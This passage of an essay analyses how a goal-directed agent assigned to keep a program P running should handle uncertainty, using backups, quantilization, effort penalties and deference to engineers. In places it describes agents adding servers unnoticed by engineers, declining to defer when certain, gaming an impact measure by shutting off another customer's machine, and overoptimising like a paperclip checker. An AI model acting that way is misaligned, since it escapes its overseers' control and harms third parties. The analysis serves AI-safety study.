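Other standards of success can be just as lenient. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its behaviour approaches the best possible in the long run. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that an agent that jumps into a trap meets this standard, because no later action could do better from inside the trap. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows that, roughly, in worlds where destruction is repeatedly possible, an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal will end up either destroyed or incapacitated. This applies to any agent that must treat every computable environment as possible at the start.

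Average rewards can hide the danger. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that in some processes, the average over many runs differs from what happens over time in a single run. Suppose each upgrade makes P 2% faster but has a 1% chance of permanently destroying it. After 1,000 upgrades, the average speed over many servers, counting servers that lost P as 0, is about 17,000 times the original, but only about one server in 23,000 still runs P.

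The agent can avoid the trap if it has some knowledge before it acts, and a person may supply that knowledge. In Kosoy's proposal, the agent can hand a decision to an advisor who never enters a trap and who takes the best long-term action at least some of the time. The agent watches what the advisor does and acts alone only when it is confident that an action is safe. Kosoy proves an upper limit on the agent's losses when there are finitely many hypotheses, states and actions. If the agent plans 16 times as far ahead, the limit on its average loss per step halves, while the number of decisions it hands over only roughly doubles. However, the method still depends on an advisor who knows which command erases P.

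Experiments with computations are usually safer, since an agent can run a calculation on a spare machine and repeat it if something goes wrong.

### What a device can't know about its own answers

Wolpert studies limits that would remain even for an agent with unlimited memory and computing power. He represents an agent as an inference device, which consists of two functions on the set of possible histories of the universe. For a history *w*, *X*(*w*) is the way the device is set up, including the question it is considering. *Y*(*w*) is its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no, and both answers occur in some history. The device infers a quantity Γ if, for each possible value γ, there is a set-up *x* with

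$$X(w) = x \;\Rightarrow\; \big(Y(w) = 1 \iff \Gamma(w) = \gamma\big) \quad \text{for every history } w$$

In other words, for each value there is a set-up that guarantees a correct answer to "Is Γ equal to γ?" Wolpert shows that observation, prediction, memory and control all have this structure, and he proves three limits on it:

- For every device, there is some quantity it can't infer.
- Two devices can't infer each other's answers if every set-up of one is compatible with every set-up of the other.
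- No two devices can strongly infer each other. A device strongly infers another if it can force any set-up on the other device and, at the same time, correctly answer any yes-or-no question about the answer that results.

One quantity the device can't infer is its own answer. If someone asks it "Is your answer to this question no?", both "yes" and "no" are wrong. The proof for two devices is similar. Suppose two monitoring programs, A and B, watch over P and each other. An engineer asks A whether B will answer yes, and asks B whether A will answer no. The two monitors can't both be right. If A correctly says yes, then B says yes, which is correct only if A says no. If A correctly says no, then B says no, which is correct only if A doesn't say no.

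These results don't depend on any particular laws of physics. They would hold in a finite universe without chaos, and for computers more powerful than any Turing machine. They even hold if the device gives its answer after the event.

Wolpert's theorems don't show that any fact about P is unknowable. He also proves that for any quantity with at least three possible values, some device can infer it, and one device may be able to infer what another can't. The theorems matter most if P is the agent's own program or if P's fate depends on the agent's answer. Suppose an operator will switch P off if the agent predicts that P will keep running, and will leave it on if the agent predicts that P will stop. Any prediction the agent announces will then be false, but an observer who tells the operator nothing can still predict the outcome correctly.

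The limits also apply to guaranteed correctness, so they can change a great deal when the devices only have to be right with high probability. Wolpert measures accuracy on a scale from 0, no better than chance, to 1, always right. He constructs two devices, each compatible with every set-up of the other, that infer each other's answers with accuracy arbitrarily close to 1. A strong limit returns if the set-ups are statistically independent. In that case, if each device has two equally likely set-ups, the product of the two accuracies is at most 1/4. Both can reach 1/2, for example, if each always answers one question about the other correctly and guesses at the opposite question.

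### Whether P ever halts

If the hardware never fails and all of P's inputs are known, whether P keeps running depends only on whether its code halts. Deciding this is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every program.

To see why, suppose a programmer had a perfect checker. The programmer could use it to write a program D that works as follows:

1. D takes the code of any program as its input.
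2. D uses the checker to find out whether that program halts when it receives its own code.
3. D does the opposite. It loops forever if the checker's verdict is "halts", and halts if the verdict is "never halts".

When D receives its own code, it halts if and only if it doesn't halt, so a perfect checker is impossible.

The argument assumes a machine with unlimited memory and a single method for all programs. It doesn't show that the question is hard for P in particular. If P waits for a request, answers it in at most 1,000 steps and goes back to waiting, a programmer can easily prove that P never halts by itself. A designer who can choose P can choose a program with such a proof.

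For other programs, a proof may not exist. Whatever axioms mathematicians use, as long as those axioms don't prove falsehoods, some programs run forever but can't be proved to. Otherwise a computer could solve the halting problem by running any given program while searching for a proof that it never halts. Probabilities don't provide a simple way around this. Demski and Garrabrant explain that no computable set of probabilities can be consistent with everything that follows from a rich enough mathematical theory. If an agent starts from inconsistent probabilities and updates them on each theorem it proves, its beliefs can swing wildly. Demski and Garrabrant describe logical induction, which Garrabrant and others introduced in 2016, as an early attempt at a better method.

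In principle, a computer can determine whether a program on a machine with finite memory will ever halt. A machine with *n* bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states. If it is deterministic and receives no inputs, then within 2ⁿ steps it must either halt or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats the same cycle forever. But the number of states doubles with every extra bit. With 64 bits, going through all of them at a billion steps a second would take about 585 years. With 300 bits, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. With a megabyte of memory, the number of states has about 2.4 million digits.

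These are worst cases, since most practical programs halt or repeat themselves much sooner. But a machine can't use this method on its own full memory, because a counter that goes up to 2ⁿ already takes about *n* bits. Lewandowski and colleagues mention a similar limit for the exact complexity of a finite automaton's behaviour. A computer can find that complexity by trying every program, but this takes more resources than the automaton has.

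The deadline in the goal makes the problem easier. An agent can find out whether P halts before T by running a copy of P for the required number of steps, even if P has unlimited memory. The answer comes too late to be useful unless the agent's computer is faster than P's server. At twice the speed, it takes six months to check a year of P's future. The copy also needs the same inputs as P, and if those include what users will send next March, part of the uncertainty is factual after all.

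### Boundaries that nobody has drawn

Suppose the agent knows exactly what the server is doing. An operator has suspended P, P's memory is intact, and the processor is working on something else. The agent still gives probability 0.6 to the interpretation that a suspended program counts as running and 0.4 to the interpretation that it doesn't.

Every observation of the server has the same probability under both readings, because they differ only in how they classify its state. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the odds at 3 to 2, as it did for the perfect forgery. With the forgery, though, P either was or wasn't running, even if the agent could never find out which, whereas here there may be no further fact to discover.

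This conclusion assumes that nothing in the designer's intentions or earlier use of the word settles the case. If the designer had a clear but unstated intention, the agent would be uncertain about a fact, namely what the designer meant.

If the designer never had an intention, the agent's questions may shape the answer. Demski and Garrabrant compare a very capable AI to someone trying to help a toddler. By choosing the right questions, the helper may be able to make the toddler seem to want almost anything. Similarly, an engineer might say yes to both "Has P survived the suspension?" and "Has P stopped?", in which case the agent would be choosing the boundary by how it worded the question.

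The designer can leave the case to a named procedure, such as "a suspension counts if the operations team rules that it does". The agent can then treat the question as a factual one about how the team will rule, and gather evidence as usual, as long as it can still identify the team.

### Is near-certainty enough?

An engineer might object that nobody is ever certain of anything and that servers keep running anyway. For the goal about P, there is a precise argument in favour of this view, because U is never below 0 or above 1. Let ε be the total probability of all the hypotheses the agent can't rule out but doesn't take seriously. Suppose that under the remaining hypotheses, action *a* has an expected utility higher than action *b* by *d*. At worst, the doubtful hypotheses favour *b* by 1, so

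$$E[U \mid a] - E[U \mid b] \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\,d - \varepsilon$$

Action *a* is therefore still better if *d* is greater than ε/(1 − ε). With odds of 99 to 1, this threshold is about 0.01. In the power-supply example, moving P to a healthy server had an expected utility of 0.95, compared with about 0.31 for leaving it where it was. A 1% chance that someone had forged the evidence couldn't reverse that choice, provided the new process counts as P.

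The argument is weaker when the options are close. Suppose the status page looks normal, and the agent can send an engineer to inspect the server. If the page is accurate, the visit lowers P's chance of lasting by 0.001, because the engineer might knock a cable loose. If a fan is broken and the page doesn't show it, the visit raises P's chance from 0.1 to 0.9. If the probability of a broken fan is 1%, the possible repair raises P's overall chance by about 0.008 and the risk to the cable lowers it by about 0.001, so the visit is worthwhile, but it isn't if the probability is 0.01%. If the page is equally likely to look normal whether or not the fan is broken, watching it won't help the agent decide which probability is right.

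Small doubts can also add up over a long period. Suppose an agent initially considers every possible daily success rate for the server equally likely, and the server then works for 1,000 days without failing. By Laplace's rule of succession, the probability that it works tomorrow is 1,001/1,002, or about 0.999. The probability that it works on each of the next 1,000 days is only 1,001/2,001, or about 0.50, and the probability that it works forever is 0. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* describes a prior that puts half its weight on a success rate of exactly 100%. After the same 1,000 days, an agent with this prior would assign a probability of about 0.999 to the server working forever. The two agents nearly agree about tomorrow, and they disagree about a distant T only because their priors differ.

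The agent's confidence may also be misplaced. In the example of the loose wire, it was repeatedly more than 99% sure that a working power supply was failing. Its estimate of ε can't account for a hypothesis it has never considered.

The objection is therefore sound for most everyday decisions about P, where the options differ clearly and the agent can check its model against the server. It is also sound for halting, if a programmer can verify P's loops. It is much less convincing for a permanent mistake that nobody has made before, because the agent has no record of similar cases to check its confidence against. It doesn't apply to a suspension that the engineers have never ruled on, because the agent can be 99.99% sure of the state of every memory cell and still have no better reason to give one interpretation a probability of 0.6 than 0.4.

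## How an agent can act on the uncertainty that remains

An agent that maximises expected utility can nearly always make success slightly more likely. Nothing in U gives it a reason to stop once it has done enough, even though U has a maximum of 1 and an end date.

Suppose the server that runs P closes tomorrow, and the goal is for at least one copy of P to run until T. The agent can start *n* backup copies on independent servers, each with a 0.1 chance of failing. It also gives probability 0.02 to the designer's definition excluding such copies, in which case none of them counts. The probability of success is then

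$$\Pr(\text{success}) = 0.98\,(1 - 10^{-n})$$

| Backups | Probability of success | Gain from one more backup | Most the agent could gain by settling the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.882 | 0.088 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 0.0088 | 0.0198 |
| 3 | 0.979 | 0.00088 | 0.01998 |

The last column assumes that if copies don't count, the agent can find an equally reliable way to protect P that does count. Once it has two backups, the agent can gain more by settling the definition than by adding a third, and no number of backups can raise the probability above 0.98. But an agent that can't settle the definition still has a reason to start a hundredth copy, because U doesn't subtract anything for the resources a copy uses.

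Nick Bostrom made a similar argument about checking in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it always gains more by becoming surer that there are ten than by stopping, so it could turn most of the available resources into equipment for checking.

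An agent may keep acting on the remaining uncertainty even when its goal has a deadline. *Task (AI goal)*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment and mathematics, retells the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. The broomstick's utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 p.m. and 0 otherwise. When the cauldron looks full, the broomstick still allows for a faulty camera or a corrupted memory, so it pours in another bucket and eventually floods the workshop.

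People rarely behave like this, because checking the front door for the tenth time takes time from other things they want. An agent that cares only about P has a weaker reason to hold back, which is that big projects can put P at risk. The fourth backup adds less than 0.001 to the probability of success, so it isn't worthwhile if renting another server has a 0.1% chance of alarming the engineers into shutting everything down. The agent loses this reason to hold back if it can add servers without anyone noticing.

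### Thresholds, charges and end dates

The designer could let the agent carry out any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. Two backups would then be enough, and the agent would have no reason to prefer three. If the designer set the threshold at 0.99, no number of backups would meet it, and the agent would have to settle the definition first.

A threshold permits moderate plans but doesn't require them, since a plan with a thousand backups also passes. Arbital's *Mild optimization* points out that an agent able to modify itself could probably meet its threshold by turning itself into a maximiser. The agent can also maximise in less drastic ways throughout its planning, because taking the highest-scoring option is often as easy as taking a random one that is good enough. The designer therefore has to specify how the agent chooses among the plans that pass, and has to take the same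 care with the agent's parts, such as a routine designed to save as much memory as possible.

A penalty for effort gives the agent a reason to stop. If the penalty is 0.001 in utility per backup, the agent starts three, because the fourth would add only 0.00088. If the penalty is a hundred times smaller, it starts five. The size of the penalty matters little in this example because each backup adds only a tenth as much as the one before. What the penalty covers matters more, because an agent penalized only for its own computing time might build a second agent to do the work. The designer therefore has to count the second agent's effort too.

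The designer could also penalise the agent for side effects, but would have to say which changes count and what to compare them with. If the comparison is with a world where the agent does nothing, and P would have stopped in that world, then P's continued running is itself a side effect. Arbital adds that a low-impact agent may still try as hard as it can to reduce its measured impact to zero. For example, if the designer measures impact by the data centre's total power consumption, the agent might switch off another customer's machine to offset the power used by a new backup.

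A fixed end date prevents one kind of excessive effort, because nothing the agent does after T can affect whether P ran until T. An agent that must finish a job "as soon as possible" can keep checking forever that it has finished. But the end date doesn't limit effort before T or prevent damage afterwards, and the designer has to decide what happens to the leftover backups. The agent also can't be certain that T has passed. If there is one chance in a million that its clock is fast, it still gains slightly by protecting P for longer, unless it is penalized for doing so.

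A related approach is to shorten the period over which the agent learns to plan. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes "myopic" training, which ignores any outcome beyond a limited time. It cites work by Farquhar and colleagues, who combined this training with feedback from an overseer who approves or rejects steps. The combination avoided multi-step cheating by language-model agents. An agent trained to look one day ahead would have no reason of its own to prepare for a power failure next month, so the overseer would have to value such preparations.

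### Choosing at random among ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor proposed another remedy, quantilization, in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the plans human operators use to keep servers running. It ranks these plans by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, which is the best 1% if *q* = 0.01. Operators often start one to three backups and practically never start a million, so the quantilizer is very unlikely to do so either.

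The formal guarantee concerns harms that the utility function leaves out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the designer's true utility as *U* + *I*, where *U* is the stated part and *I* the unstated part. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* among ordinary actions, and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. Then

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

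If *I* is never positive and ordinary actions have an average unstated cost of at most *k*, it follows that

$$E_Q[U + I] \;\ge\; E_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q}$$

For instance, if one ordinary plan in 100,000 involves breaking into another company's servers, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks such a plan at most one time in 1,000. A maximiser would pick it every time if it had the highest score. Lowering *q* gives better plans but weakens this guarantee.

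The guarantee depends on *I*, the unstated part, having an upper limit. Carey proves that if *I* has a lower limit but no upper limit, either plain maximisation or plain imitation of the ordinary actions has a better guarantee than quantilization. If *I* has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks in which the stated reward differed from the true one. In one, the stated reward for a simulated hopping robot was how far it leaned forward, so the maximiser leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximiser on all three tasks. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did much better than imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task to which the guarantee applied. The quantilizers learned from a limited number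 of recorded games and only approximated ideal quantilizers, so these results are weak evidence about the method.

If an agent makes many decisions, the designer has to apply the limit to its whole plan. If the agent chose from the best tenth of actions at each of ten steps, a harmful sequence could become up to 10 billion times as likely as under ordinary behaviour. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* shows that an efficient algorithm can find a suitable policy for step-by-step problems with finitely many states.

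Demski and Garrabrant ask where the designer would get a trusted distribution of ordinary actions. For P, it could come from operators' records, but these might contain no plan that would keep a program running for fifty years. A quantilizer would then probably fail if T were fifty years away. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* predicts that this sort of conservative optimisation will significantly reduce performance and is unlikely to be cost-effective.

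### Readings with different scales

Quantilization also doesn't settle what the goal means. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.9 to the reading "at least one copy runs" and weight 0.1 to "the number of copies at T". It can keep one secure copy, which is certain to last, or try for a million copies, which will all run with probability 0.8 and otherwise all fail. The obvious method is to average the scores:

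$$\text{one secure copy: } 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 1.0$$

$$\text{a million copies: } 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 800{,}000 \approx 80{,}000$$

The less likely reading determines the choice because its numbers are larger, but those numbers depend on an arbitrary unit. If the designer had counted copies in millions, the preferences under that reading would be the same, but the scores would be about 0.90 for the secure copy and 0.80 for the million copies, so the agent would keep the secure copy. Counting in millions amounts to setting both scales to run from 0 to 1.

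Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparisons, and it arises when someone is unsure which moral theory is right. One popular proposal weights each theory's assessment of an action by the probability that the theory is true. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* illustrates the difficulty with two forms of utilitarianism. Halving people's average wellbeing to quadruple the population is wrong under average utilitarianism but required under total utilitarianism. To weigh these assessments against each other, we need a common scale. Total utilitarianism decides almost every real choice if we assume that the theories agree about worlds with one person, but average utilitarianism does if we assume that they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people. The readings of the goal about P differ in much the same way, since they agree about worlds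 with no copy or one.

The article looks for a scale that gives equally probable theories equal influence. One method, used by the 0-to-1 scale, makes the gap between the best and worst options' scores the same for every theory. The article tentatively prefers to equalise the variance, a measure of how widely a theory's scores are spread. If the agent's third option is to do nothing, the secure copy scores highest under both methods. The million copies would score higher only if the weight on "number of copies" exceeded about 0.20 with the 0-to-1 scale, or about 0.18 with equal variances.

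It is unclear whether readings should have equal influence. The article mentions the objections that we can be unfair to people but not to theories, and that more may be at stake under some theories than others. One person, the designer, wrote P's goal and can state the exchange rate between readings, which moral philosophers usually cannot do for moral theories. We could ask the designer how much risk to the last copy they would accept in return for a million more copies.

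Without such an answer, a scale based only on the available options can make a choice depend on an option the agent rejects. Suppose the million copies have a 0.95 chance of running. On the 0-to-1 scales they score 0.95, above the secure copy's 0.90. Now add a third option, a billion copies with a 0.1 chance of running. It scores only 0.10, but it makes the top of the scale for the number of copies a thousand times higher. The million copies' score then drops to about 0.86, so the agent chooses the secure copy instead.

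*Intertheoretic utility comparison* states that no method can completely prevent irrelevant options from changing the choice if it respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one theory decide everything. No such method is immune to lying either, so if two teams of engineers supplied the readings, one might gain influence by misreporting its preferences. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) applies equal variances to agents that learn from rewards, and also finds a case where an irrelevant option changes the choice.

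The designer can reduce the problem by fixing the scale in advance, using all the decisions the agent might ever face, weighted by their prior probability. The normalisation article favours this approach, partly because scales set separately for each decision can lead an agent to choose A over B, B over C and C over A. But the agent then has to take every possible decision into account. The number of copies also has no upper limit, so the designer would have to invent one to use a 0-to-1 scale.

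The agent could avoid comparisons by following the most probable reading. But *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* argues that this approach can prescribe a series of choices that is worse according to every theory the agent takes seriously. The paper finds the same fault in equal variances and several other methods.

Another way to avoid a common scale is to rank the readings, so that the number of copies matters only when two options are equally good for keeping at least one copy running. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* uses such a ranking to make an instruction to shut down outweigh any benefit from the agent's task. Ranking works less well for the two readings of P, because the agent will almost never find two options exactly equal. Even a one-in-a-trillion difference in the chance that at least one copy survives would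 outweigh any number of copies.

Some theorists also let the weights depend on the situation. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) note that theories that judge actions by their consequences assume the agent can predict those consequences, which it often can't. They show that a method that accounts for this can violate the weak Pareto principle, which says that an option that is better on every theory should also be better overall. They consider this a variation of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses in the combined data. The agent that protects P can avoid this by keeping its weights fixed, since what the designer meant doesn't depend on which option the agent is considering.

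### Worst-case choice

A cautious agent might judge each option by its lowest score under any reading. It would still have to compare scores from different readings, even though this rule seems to avoid choosing weights.

| Rule | One secure copy | A million copies | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, original scales | 1.0 | About 80,000 | A million copies |
| Average, 0-to-1 scales | 0.90 | 0.80 | One secure copy |
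| Worst case, original scales | 1.0 | 0.80 | One secure copy |
| Worst case, 0-to-1 scales | 0.000001 | 0.80 | A million copies |

Changing the scale also reverses the worst-case choice, but in the opposite direction. On the 0-to-1 scales, one copy is almost a complete failure if the goal is the number of copies, so the cautious agent tries for a million. It does this even if it gives that reading a weight of one in a billion.

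An agent that chooses by the worst case must limit which interpretations of its goal it considers, because no strategy could guarantee a good result if the unstated part of the goal could be anything. Carey's analysis of quantilization sets such a limit by assuming that the unstated part has an upper bound and that the unstated harm of ordinary actions averages at most *k*. Under these assumptions, the quantilizer is the best worst-case choice.

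### When asking is worth the cost

An agent that averages or prepares for the worst treats ambiguity in the goal as a risk, although a person might be able to remove it. On the 0-to-1 scales, the agent gets 0.90 by keeping the secure copy. If it first asks which reading the designer meant, it can keep the secure copy under one and try for a million under the other:

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.98$$

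The answer is therefore worth 0.08, and the agent should ask if asking costs less than that.

The choice of scale also affects this calculation. On the original scales the answer is worth 0.18, but losing three of the million copies to a delay would cancel that benefit. An agent that considers only the worst case gains nothing from the answer on either pair of scales, because asking doesn't improve its worst outcome. The case for asking is therefore strongest for an agent that averages over readings on comparable scales.

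*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) studies when an assistant based on a language model should ask its user a question. It uses assistance games, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes as games where a human and a robot share a reward that depends on a goal only the human knows. Since a result can be partly good, the assistant doesn't always have to find out exactly what the user wants.

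An agent that asks must also be willing to accept the answer. In the power-supply example, leaving P alone was worth about 0.31, and copying it to a healthy server was worth 0.95 or 0, depending on whether the copy counted as P. If the agent thinks the copy counts with probability 0.6, copying without asking has an expected utility of 0.57. Letting an engineer decide raises this to about 0.70 if the engineer is always right, and is still better than copying without asking if the engineer is wrong less than about 25% of the time. But if the agent is certain that the copy counts, even a small chance that the engineer is wrong gives it a reason not to defer.

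*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that a robot always leaves control with a fully rational human, but leaves it with a human who makes mistakes only if the robot represents its own uncertainty about what that human wants. Even representing this uncertainty may not be enough. The paper also warns against forcing people to choose between options they can't compare, because they may answer differently each time, which makes them look irrational and gives the robot less reason to defer. An engineer who has never decided whether a suspended program counts as running should therefore be able to answer "I don't know" as well as "yes" or "no".

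People's answers may also change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) considers a human and an assistant who play repeatedly, and measures how far their joint results fall short of a standard. It proves that learning has fundamental limits when the human's preferences can react to earlier rounds. The engineers' view of suspension might change once they see what the agent does with their first answer.

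Language models don't reliably ask when an instruction is unclear. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), three OpenAI models placed pieces by following instructions, some of which were ambiguous. When the models saw the pieces as images, GPT-5 asked for clarification in 16.7% of turns, GPT-5.5 in 6.2% and GPT-4.1 in 3.5%. With text descriptions, the rates were 23.8%, 8.8% and 1.6%. In the image version, all three models were more likely to hold back from acting when their reported beliefs were more spread out, but the connection was weak. GPT-5.5, the newest of the three, asked less often than GPT-5, so better models won't necessarily ask more. A low rate isn't always a fault, because the answer isn't always useful enough to justify asking.

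An agent can also put unlimited effort into asking questions. The engineer may have misheard the question, so the agent can become slightly surer by asking again, and surer still by asking a second engineer. As with backups, each answer usually adds less than the one before, but the gain never reaches zero. The designer therefore has to apply the threshold or the penalty for effort to questions too.
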